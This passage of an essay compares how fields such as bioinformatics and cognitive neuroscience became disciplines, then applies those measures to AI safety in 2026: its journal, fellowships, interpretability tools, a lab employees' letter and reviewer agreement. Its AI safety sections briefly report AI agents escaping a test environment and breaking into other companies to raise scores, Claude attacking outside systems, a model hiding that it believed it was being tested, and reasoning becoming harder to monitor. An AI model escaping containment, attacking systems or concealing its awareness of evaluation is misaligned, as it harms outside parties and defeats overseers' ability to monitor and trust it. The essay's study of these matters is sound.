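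This happened in nanotechnology, where papers still largely used the vocabulary of established fields. By Marcovich and Shinn's count, articles on carbon nanotubes and fullerenes (hollow molecules made of carbon) rose from 5 in 1990 to 12,361 in 2010, so a great deal of research can develop around shared materials without producing a discipline. Cognitive science also fits the prediction, since AI researchers and psychologists each adapted scripts to their own purposes and later drifted apart.

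In cognitive neuroscience, by contrast, sharing PET scanners seems to have brought psychologists and neuroscientists closer together. This may be because a psychology department could not adapt a scanner to its own purposes and then work without other specialists. A shared instrument probably helps form a discipline only while people from one field need people from another each time they use it.

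In bioinformatics this need has faded. The Sloan Foundation created its fellowships in computational and evolutionary molecular biology in 2002. Its *Conclusion of the Sloan Research Fellowships in Computational & Evolutionary Molecular Biology* (2020) explains that it was ending them because computing had become part of ordinary training and practice in those branches of biology. First-rate research in those branches without computing had become hard to find.

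In 2003 the bioinformatician Lincoln Stein predicted that bioinformatics would no longer be separate from mainstream biology by 2012. Stein (2008), in *Bioinformatics: alive and kicking*, called himself half right. Almost every biology programme in North America, Europe and Asia now taught some bioinformatics, but the number of specialised degrees had also grown. When he recruited for a computing department at a cancer institute, almost all the young researchers he interviewed asked about laboratory space. He now predicted that by 2012 bioinformatics would be stronger than ever but bioinformaticians would be gone. This was too bold. In the British survey of 2010 and 2011, most respondents still described their work as bioinformatics, although the survey invited only people already involved in the field.

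Bioinformatics may have survived biologists' growing skill because that skill came late. By the time easy web-based tools were common in biology, around 2008, the field already had a society and dozens of degree programmes. By contrast, scientists could buy a working probe microscope six years after its invention, before nanotechnology had any of the markers. Two cases cannot establish this, but they suggest that how long an instrument remains difficult to use affects whether a field forms.

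### Paying for careers

Hybrid positions are the condition that best fits the outcomes. All three of the better-formed fields had them before they had a society, and the other two had few. But they cannot explain every step in forming a field, since bioinformatics already had a journal in 1985, before the first hybrid position in the table.

The earliest hybrid positions could not have resulted from their fields' success, because those fields hardly existed yet. Nobody seems to have created the positions in order to found a discipline. Edinburgh wanted to broaden its science degree, the NIH wanted to strengthen its claim to the genome project, and Steven Petersen wanted to study attention.

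The Sloan Foundation paid mainly for centres and meetings in cognitive science but for fellowships in computational biology, which later developed more of the markers. This suggests that funders should support people's careers rather than joint events or projects.

But the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation also kept paying for meetings, and in 1999 it gave Rutgers University $361,778 for a programme of workshops and visits in computational molecular biology. It later helped to start twelve master's programmes, according to Stephan and Black, and its research fellowships continued until 2021. Computational biology therefore received several kinds of support for about 25 years, while George Miller complained that the foundation had not followed up its programme in cognitive science. The duration of the support may have mattered as much as what it paid for. Drug companies were also hiring computational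 biologists, and cognitive scientists had no comparable employers.

Nanotechnology is another reason to doubt that the amount of money matters most. *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) compares the growth of new ideas in science and scholarship to social movements. One of its propositions is that a movement is more likely to succeed if it has access to key resources. *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014) lists research funding, employment, access to rare equipment or data, and prestige among these resources. Nanotechnology had plenty of all of these except jobs in its own name. STS had some jobs but little else. If all resources counted equally, nanotechnology should have become the stronger discipline, so the proposition fits these two cases only if employment counts for more than the rest.

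Frickel and Gross could reply that they describe only what is likely, or that nanotechnology is not a movement in their sense. Their theory covers programmes that challenge what others in the field expect, and a chemist who starts calling her particles nanotechnology does not challenge those expectations.

They also propose that a movement is more likely to succeed if its members can spend a long time with potential recruits. The cognitive neuroscientists' summer institute and Cornell's graduate training fit this well. The microscope builders' laboratories offered the same kind of contact, but the biologists who trained there went home and remained biologists. Contact seems to build a field only if the recruits can then make a career in it.

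A fellowship may only postpone that problem. One scientist told NHGRI about a researcher with doctorates in mathematics and in electrical engineering and computer science. The researcher had done excellent work on the genome, but the scientist expected him to have trouble finding a mathematics or computer science department that would hire him for it. A computer science doctoral student with a biology degree could not settle on a thesis topic, because a program that was very useful to biologists might contain nothing new for computer scientists. The review concluded that a new discipline ideally needs its own department. Most of the people interviewed were trying to set up such departments or programmes, so they were unlikely to disagree, but the two examples show why they wanted them.

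One interviewee argued for ordinary research grants over career awards, because grant holders have already shown they can produce new findings and can train students on the project. Someone whose salary comes from a career award may fail to win a grant when the award ends. This is a reasonable argument about choosing individuals, but it works less well as a plan for founding a discipline, since nanotechnology grants also trained many students, usually in their supervisors' existing departments.

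Marcovich and Shinn think most scientists return to their home discipline after a joint project, but those who take part in a series of projects can become detached from it and start a new specialty. This suggests that project money might have a more lasting effect when it funds the same scientists repeatedly. The five cases do not allow a proper test of this because nobody seems to have followed individual scientists from one nanotechnology grant to the next.

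A field probably forms only if hybrid positions last long enough for their holders to learn a second field, and if a university is willing to keep some of those people afterwards. At Cornell, the federal training grant and the new department came in the same year. The need for lasting posts is close to one of the signs that a field has already formed, which is that it has posts of its own. The best evidence that lasting posts help a field form therefore comes from jobs that universities created before the field had a name or a society.

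### Stakes that outlast the grant

STS formed without a common stake, so one is not necessary. The first journal and the first degree in bioinformatics came before the genome project, so the project cannot explain them. It better explains the field's later growth.

Bioinformatics also outlasted the genome project, which ended in 2003. By that year *Science* was carrying fewer advertisements for bioinformatics jobs than in 1997. Stein recalls that biotechnology and drug companies began large layoffs, and that the publisher O'Reilly cancelled a planned series of bioinformatics textbooks. The decline was not permanent, which suggests that the genome project was not all that held the field together. Biologists still needed help with their data, and by 2008 a single machine could read 1.7 billion letters of DNA, more than half the length of the human genome, in two or three days.

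Cognitive neuroscientists also wanted to know where mental operations happen in the brain, a question nobody could finish answering in a three-year programme. The question outlasted their first grants, and the federal government later paid for similar training. In contrast, nanoscientists did not need the social scientists' results, and the centres where the two groups worked together closed when the grants ended.

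A stake can therefore hold a field together only if it outlasts the funding programme. Two groups that need each other only to qualify for a grant have no reason to keep working together when it ends. But even a lasting stake, such as the water supply in the Everglades, does not necessarily produce a discipline.

### Rival explanations

The number of parent disciplines distinguishes the fields that formed from those that did not just as well as hybrid positions do. Among those that formed, bioinformatics and cognitive neuroscience each had two main parents and STS had three. Among those that did not, cognitive science had six and nanotechnology had dozens. This is the opposite of what one might expect from Galison's guess that a pidgin lasts longer with three or more groups.

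There is a simple reason why more parents might make things harder. One person can learn to work in two disciplines, but hardly in six. The number of pairs among n disciplines is

n(n − 1)/2

Two disciplines form one pair, three form three, and six form fifteen. A funder that can pay for thirty hybrid positions could place all of them between biology and computer science, where the people who hold them can read and judge one another's work. Spread evenly across the fifteen pairs formed by cognitive science's six disciplines, the same thirty positions would provide only two per pair. So the number of parent disciplines may matter because it determines how many careers the same money can support in each pair.

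However, the number of parent disciplines depends on who counts them. Miller considered only three of cognitive science's six disciplines central, which would give it the same number as STS, while Cornell's STS department drew its staff from about eight fields. *The Laws of the Evolution of Research Fields* (Coccia, 2018) examined papers on astrobiology, evolutionary robotics and the microbes that live in the human body. In each field, three to five disciplines produced more than 80% of the papers. A field with many parent disciplines may therefore depend on only a few of them.

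Coccia also found that one critical discipline tends to steer a field's development. All three fields he chose were growing, so a dominant parent discipline does not prevent growth, though he did not examine whether the fields had become disciplines. Having a dominant parent does not separate the five cases here either. Psychologists are the largest group in cognitive science, but biologists had more power in bioinformatics, and neuroscience is much larger than psychology. Dominance better explains which marker is weak, such as bioinformaticians' control over how their work is judged.

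Student demand helped bioinformatics grow, but demand can sustain a degree without turning its subject into a discipline. When Stephan and Black surveyed 74 American institutions with bioinformatics programmes in 2003, 44 replied, and 22 of those described student demand as great. One graduate programme had 170 applicants for 16 places. The people who ran these programmes had an interest in reporting strong demand, and the first degrees were older than the survey. Cognitive science also attracted enough students to fill bachelor's programmes at 33 institutions, but those institutions did not agree on what to teach.

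A growing job market is a more serious rival, because firms wanted bioinformaticians before most universities trained them. But the programmes kept growing after the market turned:

| | 1999 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Known training programmes | 21 | 74 |
| Doctoral programmes that supplied data | 9 | 24 |
| Students and fellows in responding programmes | 169 | 881 |

Seven doctoral programmes opened in 1999 and seven more by 2003. Over the same period, the number of advertised positions fell and the large pay premium for bioinformaticians almost disappeared. Stephan and Black titled the journal version of their study *Bioinformatics training programs are hot but the labor market is not* (2005). Universities had responded to the boom so slowly that many of their graduates reached the job market after it had ended.

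The strongest demand now came from universities, partly because they needed people to teach in the new programmes. In one sense a discipline works this way, training the people it later hires, but the demand could also have been a bubble, with programmes producing teachers for more programmes. Stein counted at least 74 degree programmes in the United States and Canada in 2008, so the number had not collapsed. However, the two totals come from different lists, and their match does not show that the same programmes survived.

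The boom probably explains why universities opened so many programmes, but not why they kept them. The job market explains even less in the other fields, because jobs help a discipline when employers want people with its particular training. STS had no industry to hire its graduates, and firms that wanted nanotechnologists could hire chemists and engineers.

The order in which institutions appeared does not explain the outcomes either. STS had posts before it had a journal, and cognitive neuroscience began with a summer institute. Bioinformatics and cognitive science both began with a journal, but bioinformatics ended up with more of the markers than any of the other fields. Enthusiasts can start a journal or society whenever they like, but getting universities to hire people or agree on a curriculum is harder.

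### What five cases cannot show

The three conditions (an instrument, hybrid positions and a common stake) can be present or absent in eight combinations. The five cases cover only four of these, if we count a partial condition as absent. Bioinformatics and cognitive neuroscience had all three conditions, nanotechnology had only the instrument, STS had only hybrid positions, and cognitive science had none. No field had an instrument and hybrid positions without a common stake, so we cannot tell whether the stake added anything to the other two.

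The match between hybrid positions and outcomes could also be luck. There are ten ways to choose three fields out of five, so a condition scattered at random over three fields would have a one-in-ten chance of picking exactly the three that formed. Shared instruments and hybrid positions each appeared in three fields. If neither had any effect and they were unrelated, the chance that at least one would match was

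1 − 0.9² = 0.19

or 19%. With ten such conditions, it would be 65%. The rival explanations add to the number of attempts, and one of them, the number of parent disciplines, also matched. Changing the definition of a condition after seeing the cases makes a match easier still. The idea that an instrument must keep its users dependent on one another, for example, came from comparing scanners with microscopes, so the same comparison cannot confirm it.

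The cases were also chosen because people already knew how they had turned out, and even the least successful of them is famous. If many forgotten fields, such as neutronics, also had people in hybrid positions, those positions would look much less important. A fairer test would follow every interdisciplinary programme started in a given year, including those that soon disappeared.

The five cases are also not independent. Sloan money for cognitive science helped to start cognitive neuroscience, which may therefore have grown partly at the expense of cognitive science. Frickel told Muehlhauser that attempts to found new fields may come in waves, as protests do, with earlier movements helping later ones. His examples were social psychology and criminology in the 1930s and the degree programmes in women's studies and African American studies that universities created in the 1970s, though he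 thought the list was far from comprehensive.

Scholars disagree about which fields formed. Marcovich and Shinn include cognitive science in a list of recent sub-disciplines with university departments, while Núñez and colleagues concluded that it never became a coherent field. Measuring a field's independence on a continuous scale would avoid some of these disagreements. *A bird's-eye view of scientific trading* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2012) treats citations as trade between 221 subject categories and considers a field more independent the more it cites itself. But self-citation tends to be high in specialised fields with ties to a profession, such as law, dentistry and nursing, so the measure may show how closed a field is rather than how well it judges its own work.

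Their figures also show that a field can gain influence without becoming independent. Nanotechnology has the weakest markers of the five fields. But while citations overall rose by 21% between 2007 and 2009, citations to nanoscience and nanotechnology rose by 168%, the largest increase in any category. Some of that growth came from a 77% increase in the number of papers published.

Frickel warned that even detailed case studies do not by themselves produce general knowledge, and he wanted more research comparing fields and countries. When he spoke to Muehlhauser in 2014, he was still looking for a systematic way to identify new intellectual movements across many disciplines and several decades.

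## AI safety in 2026 by the same measures

Unlike the other five cases, AI safety has no known outcome yet. Most of its papers appear at machine-learning conferences, but mathematicians, lawyers and others also take part.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine much more intelligent than people could escape control and cause human extinction. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such fears into five engineering problems. An AI system may do damage as a side effect of its task, exploit a flaw in how people score it (reward hacking), act dangerously while trying things out, or fail in conditions its training did not cover. Its work may also be too long or difficult for people to check, a problem researchers call scalable oversight.

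In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine with the goal of making paperclips uses up the world to make them. An engineer can study the same kind of failure in a simulated robot that knocks over a vase while crossing a room, without having any opinion about superintelligence. This is trade in Galison's sense. The word "alignment" also passes easily between groups, as "information" once did between engineers and psychologists. Many safety researchers treat it as a property they can test by checking whether a system pursues the goals its designers intended. Researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination by systems already in use, tend to ask whose goals those are.

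Lawyers have joined late. In January 2026, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues argued in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that alignment researchers had generally overlooked law as a source of knowledge about how AI systems should act and how to make them do so. Its 17 authors include lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists.

### Papers and people

*Whose Safety?* (2026), an analysis of papers at AI conferences, counted 34 on safety in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Papers on AI ethics rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same period, and safety overtook ethics in 2025. *Brainrot* (2026) counted over 2,000 safety papers in 2025, about 12% of all papers at an overlapping set of conferences. It uses a broader definition of safety, in which "information hazards" are the largest topic. The gap between the two counts shows that people have not agreed on what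 belongs in the field.

Estimates of the number of people in AI safety vary even more. Roytburg and Miller collected papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 9,634 authors who had written on safety but not ethics. Only 1,233 of them had written more than one paper in the collection. Many of the other 87% are probably machine-learning researchers who wrote about safety once, or students starting their careers.

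Estimates based on working time are much smaller. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full-time on one branch of interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) gives 30 to 60 for a related line of work. These figures cover only part of the field, but they come closer to measuring a discipline's membership than a list of everyone who has published on the subject does.

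### A journal opens for submissions

MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October 2026 that a journal devoted to alignment was open for submissions. In an earlier post, *An Alignment Journal*, the journal's organisers explained that they wanted one because workshops do not provide formal publications that help a career, and papers on online forums rarely get close expert review unless they are very popular.

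The Alignment Journal promises on its website to pay reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews, and to publish a summary of the reviews with every paper. Soon after launch, it listed four papers under review, with three of the nine reviewer places filled. One paper works out when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions even if none of the reviewers is fully aligned.

*The Alignment Journal*, the announcement of the journal's editors and scope, requires a paper's main claim to matter in a way that "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark" (a standard set of test tasks). The editors will normally reject a paper without review if it only presents a benchmark, reports what someone found inside a model, or describes an attack or defence without engaging with theory. For now, they are also unlikely to consider papers on ethics, governance, cognitive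 science or security engineering.

These rules exclude much of what the field produces. *Whose Safety?* found that safety papers rely mainly on benchmarks and studies of model internals. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wants more benchmarks, and in *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of its Alignment Project agenda, it asks researchers to turn alignment's conceptual problems into measurable tasks. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, advises the journal, so the difference is not simply between rival camps. The editors may just think conferences already serve benchmark papers well enough.

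The journal does give alignment researchers a place to judge one another's work. Its eight senior editors decide what to publish, and a paper must be "the most valuable thing to read now for at least some alignment researchers". Elsewhere, the referees usually come from machine learning. Of the 1,282 safety papers that *Whose Safety?* counted in 2025, 1,255 appeared at mainstream conferences, where referees also review papers on other AI topics.

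The journal is too new to count as an established institution. A pooled philanthropic fund is paying for its first year, with extra money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and in-kind support from NTT Research. It operates under a nonprofit called Principles of Intelligence, and its organisers expect it to become independent later. Like the founders of bioinformatics, they have built something that established fields have, and now need people to use it.

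The field's closest equivalent to a scholarly society is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). Roytburg and Miller describe its community as "explicitly positioned at the intersection of safety, ethics, and alignment". Its scope is therefore broader than AI safety, as a federation of biologists' would have been broader than bioinformatics, although IASEAI does have safety in its name.

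### Who employs AI safety researchers

The biographies of the journal's editors and advisers show that some senior people in the field belong to its parent disciplines, at least by university title. Dylan Hadfield-Menell leads the Algorithmic Alignment Group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but he is an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science. Vincent Conitzer is a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, and Tim Rudner is an assistant professor of statistics at Toronto.

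Outside universities, there are now jobs specifically in AI safety. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a 2026 Fields Medal, works on OpenAI's AI safety team and is also a professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto. Paul Christiano has served as head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Daniel Murfet once held the equivalent of a tenured post in mathematics at the University of Melbourne and is now head of research at Timaeus, an organisation that studies how neural networks learn. These three are a small and unusually theoretical group, but their careers show that a researcher can now make a living from AI safety without a professorship.

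Several of them have two employers, but that does not mean they work in two disciplines. Benjamin Van Roy, for example, studies reinforcement learning (training by reward) at both Stanford and Google DeepMind. Tsimerman's two posts come closer to a hybrid position, as does Andrew Saxe's chair in theoretical neuroscience and machine learning at University College London.

Newcomers can enter through fellowships such as MATS, PIBBSS and the Anthropic Fellows Program. Anthropic's programme lasts four months, while the Sloan fellowships in computational biology lasted two years. Four months may be enough for someone who already knows machine learning to complete a project, and Anthropic's fellows have led studies that are now part of the field's literature. But that is little time for a philosopher or lawyer who has to learn machine learning first, or for an engineer who wants to understand law.

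Companies, philanthropists and governments all pay for AI safety, but for different kinds of work and different lengths of time. The journal has donors for its first year, the fellowships last months, and a job at a company can continue for as long as the company wants the work. None of these is as secure as the posts that Cornell created for science and technology studies. But company researchers can use their employer's models and computers, which few universities could match.

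Degrees are harder to assess than jobs because a student can write a thesis on alignment and receive a doctorate in computer science. Hadfield-Menell's group, for example, belongs to MIT's computer science laboratory. A census like Stephan and Black's survey of bioinformatics programmes would have to separate degrees in AI safety from degrees in other subjects that involve safety research, or it could overstate how many degrees the field has.

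People in AI safety share only some of their training. Fellowships introduce people from different backgrounds to some of the same research, but a fellow who spends four months on one project may learn little about the others. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) provides a shared list of problems for one branch of the field. Its co-authors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several independent research organisations, and universities including MIT, Harvard and Northeastern. But an agreed agenda for interpretability does not establish what someone working on law or government policy should learn.

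### Tools for looking inside a model

AI safety researchers are more likely to share tools than job titles. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has released its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Researchers can then change the model, train it further and examine its internal activity. They also share benchmarks such as MASK, which tests for deception, and HarmBench, which tests whether users can get a model to ignore its safety rules.

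Some new interpretability tools are shared in the same way. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that uses two language models to put internal activity into words. The activity at one point in a model is a long list of numbers, a. The first language model turns a into a text, t, and the second uses only that text to produce a new list, â:

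a → t → â

Training rewards the pair when â is close to a, so the text must contain enough information to rebuild much of the original list. But it does not directly reward an explanation for being true or easy to understand, and the researchers have to check for those separately. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Other methods supported these findings.

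Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code, along with trained versions for popular open-weight models. In *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026), an Anthropic fellow and a staff researcher report an improved tool for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. They also released the tool, with an online demonstration on Qwen, an open-weight model. A student at any university can try it there, but using it to investigate Claude requires access to Claude's internal activity.

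In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why his team at Anthropic has changed its priorities for such tools. The team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by dividing them into parts and describing how the parts work together. Over the past year it has moved toward work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason for the change is that a model's written reasoning may become less useful for catching problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey's team therefore considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic's team has also had to investigate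 real incidents, including Claude's attacks on outside computer systems, whose explanation may depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a move from reverse-engineering models toward solving particular safety problems and measuring the results. Two of the field's important teams now agree on a direction, which is some evidence of a common research culture. It also means that a few employers can change the priorities of a branch that may have only a few hundred full-time workers.

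These tools do less than a brain scanner to keep different specialists together. A machine-learning researcher can download a model and run a benchmark alone, and that researcher can even be an AI system. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to reduce ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy, without making the models much less capable. The agents proposed training methods, tested them and used the benchmark scores to improve them. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

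The experiment concerned failures that researchers already knew how to measure. Someone still has to decide what counts as deception and design a fair test for it, and philosophers or psychologists could help. But once the benchmark exists, researchers can use it without consulting them again. Safety researchers share instruments, but these require cooperation mainly when someone is making or revising them.

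People also disagree about whether developers should release powerful models. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign a July letter supporting open-weight models. The company said it had never advocated a ban, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Some people in AI safety see the models, their shared instrument, as one of the hazards, a problem astronomers do not have with telescopes.

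### What 1,324 signatures show about a common stake

On 28 July 2026 employees of companies that build the most capable, or "frontier", AI models published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), 1,134 of these employees had signed on the first day, and Willison put the total at 1,324 a few days later.

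A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies while trying to improve their scores. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training as a result. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that society might need time to prepare for some of the new capabilities.

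No company can achieve a coordinated slowdown alone, because a company that stops by itself may fall behind. In that sense the letter describes a common stake. But its signatories need one another mainly because they work for competitors, whereas the psychologists and neuroscientists who used brain scanners needed one another's knowledge. To help build a discipline, the problem would also have to require different kinds of expertise. Developing tools to check whether companies had slowed down might do so, since it would probably take computer engineers, lawyers and diplomats.

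Only company employees signed, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of support in the wider field. The signatories also did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI's statement, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, refers to a need to pace development "at some point in the future". People can agree to prepare for that without agreeing on when it will come or which danger would justify it.

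Researchers also disagree over which harms deserve attention now. *Whose Safety?* found only 30 papers focused on race among 3,307 safety and ethics papers at four machine-learning conferences. *Brainrot* found that 10 of about 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with threats to cognitive and mental health, such as losing skills or becoming addicted to AI. *Whose Safety?* and *Brainrot* each argue that the harm they examine is neglected, but their counts may miss research done elsewhere. *Whose Safety?* itself found that research on racial harm was concentrated at three specialised conferences, so the people who study such harms and most safety researchers attend different meetings.

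Roytburg and Miller describe two objections that help keep these groups apart. Some ethics researchers think concern about unlikely catastrophes diverts money and attention from people whom AI already harms. Some engineers reply that demands for justice or inclusion are too general to apply when training a model. The groups share some concerns, and both supported a 2023 call for a moratorium on AI research. But they have found it easier to oppose reckless development together than to agree on research priorities.

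### Who writes papers together

Roytburg and Miller tested how far these disagreements affect collaboration. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove papers that were not really about either subject. This left 6,442 papers:

| Category | Papers | Authors | Authors with at least two papers |
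|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 2,874 | 9,634 | 1,233 |
| Ethics only | 2,959 | 7,264 | 1,003 |
| Mixed | 609 | 3,792 | 2,328 |

They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking people who had written together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. Of the collaborations involving safety researchers, 73.5% were with other safety researchers, and of those involving ethics researchers, 68.2% were with other ethics researchers.

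The three percentages are consistent if, of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were between two safety researchers, 36 between two ethics researchers and 17 between one of each. Random pairing in the same proportions would put only about 51 of 100 within a group, so the division is large. But these three groups already add up to 100 without any collaborations involving mixed authors, who made up 51% of the network. The calculation must either have left these authors out or assigned each one to a side. Leaving them out would exaggerate the gap, because it would exclude many of the people who work on both subjects.

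A single paper with an ethics term can move a prolific safety researcher into the mixed category, even if the rest of that person's work concerns only safety. So the 51% does not mean that half the regular authors work equally on both subjects. The data also omit the 2025 proceedings of two of the largest machine-learning conferences and exclude preprints, which matter a good deal in AI safety.

Roytburg and Miller also found that removing the 400 best-connected authors, about 9% of the total, cut the share of collaborations between safety and ethics from 16.9% to 9.3%. The exchange therefore depends heavily on a small number of people. This would worry anyone who wants the two groups to become one field, since a few job changes could undo much of their contact.

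The result is more encouraging for AI safety alone. Members of a discipline normally work with one another, and studies of nanotechnology found little sign that its researchers did so more than those in the surrounding sciences. Safety researchers clearly form a group when compared with ethics researchers. A more demanding test would compare them with machine-learning researchers in general, whom this network leaves out. If safety researchers write papers as often with people working to make models more capable as they do with one another, they may still be a specialty within machine learning.

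### Whether experts agree on a good proposal

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) test for common standards more directly in *TASTE*. They wanted to know whether AI models could judge AI safety research proposals, and first had to find out how often human researchers agreed. They used Claude to write 135 proposals answering 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test had missed. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety then scored the proposals from 1 to 5.

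Four researchers read the proposals for each question. Each scored the proposals alone, then discussed them with a partner and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues could then compare one researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% overall afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only when the first researcher reported strong confidence, which happened in fewer than a fifth of comparisons.

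For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion. They also limited how often a proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Other researchers' scores agreed with the first researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best AI model, Claude Fable 5.

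The 77% is an estimate because the same person had not always scored both proposals in a pair. In those cases, Baig and colleagues compared scores from two researchers, one of whom might have been stricter. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Excluding ties, the 77% is based on 85 pairs. The margin of error would be about nine percentage points if the pairs were independent, but it is larger because the same proposals appear in several pairs.

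A simple model helps to interpret these percentages. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability q. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is

q² + (1 − q)²

Two independent judges would each have to be right about 87% of the time to agree 77% of the time. Agreement of 53% would correspond to each being right about 62% of the time, although with so few comparisons it could also be pure chance. Real researchers are not independent, because people who trained together may share mistakes.

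The 77% agreement rate shows that experienced researchers can often recognise the same large differences in quality. Baig and colleagues selected the pairs using one researcher's scores and confidence, and the other researchers still tended to agree. On ordinary pairs, before anyone removed the doubtful cases, researchers agreed about half the time, so the 77% does not mean that two AI safety researchers will agree on that share of proposals.

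That low figure does not prove that the field lacks a common standard either. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. Of the disagreements, 17% arose because one researcher misread something, 9% because one did not know about relevant earlier work, and 23% because the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. Physicists with identical standards could disagree for any of these reasons.

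A further 21% of disagreements concerned how to weigh a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success. These disagreements are the clearest evidence of different standards. But without a comparable figure for an established discipline, it is hard to say whether 21%, or the original 53% agreement, is unusual. Short proposals are also harder to judge than finished papers, which contain results.

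The choice of researchers probably favoured agreement, because all ten did empirical work and came from two organisations, MATS and the research centre Constellation. Adding a mathematician from the Alignment Journal's board, a lawyer and an ethics researcher would test whether the standard extends beyond people with similar training. So far, there is evidence of a partly shared standard within one part of AI safety.

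### AI safety's entry in the comparison table

On the same scoring, AI safety gets half a point for each of four markers: its journal and society, posts, core training, and standards of judgement. That makes 2 out of 5, or up to 3 depending on how one counts its degrees. It scores higher than nanotechnology and no higher than cognitive science. Its score could soon change because its journal is so new.

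Each condition was clearly present by the date given below, and some were probably present earlier. Shared tools are marked "partly" because lawyers and philosophers can do much of their work without them. Hybrid positions are also marked "partly" because many fellowships are short and some people with two employers still work in only one discipline.

| Measure | AI safety in late 2026 |
|---|---|
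| Shared instrument | Partly, by 2024 |
| Hybrid positions | Partly, by 2025 |
| Common stake | Partly, by 2023 |
| Own journal and society | Partly, journal open since October 2026 |
| Own degrees | Unclear |
| Own posts | Partly, mainly outside universities |
| Agreed core training | Partly |
| Own standards of judgement | Partly |

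## Whether AI safety should become a separate discipline, and whether the precedents apply

AI safety is young enough to develop in several directions, and people in and around it disagree about how independent it should be. They argue mostly about who should review safety research, who should employ safety researchers, and what those researchers should know, rather than about university departments as such.

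### Reviewers, careers and training

The case for separate reviewers starts from what safety researchers have to prove. Most AI researchers try to show what a system can do on average. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety researchers have to show what a system will not do, even in the worst case. Testing is a poor way to establish that. If a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is

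(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails on average once in 1,000 uses, it takes about 3,000 trials to bring the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. Even then, the trials have to resemble real use, and the system must not behave better because it detects that it is being tested. A referee used to comparing average scores may accept a success rate of 99.9% without asking what happened in the other 0.1% of cases.

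Navaie proposes eight principles for safety claims, including independent verification. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an outside replication, audit or attack on its central claim. With so few papers, the true share could be as high as 28%. The measure is also harsh, because a paper that reports a new result can rarely cite a replication of it. A fairer test would check for later replications and compare safety research with other machine learning research.

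*An Alignment Journal* makes a more practical complaint, that referees at traditional journals often do not know the alignment literature and that machine-learning conferences rely on rushed and weakly motivated reviewers. The Alignment Journal's organisers expected to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. Under one tentative schedule, an adequate review of a 20-page paper, delivered within three weeks, would earn $600. Payment may attract experts from other fields who have no other reason to help, but it also makes the journal more dependent on its donors.

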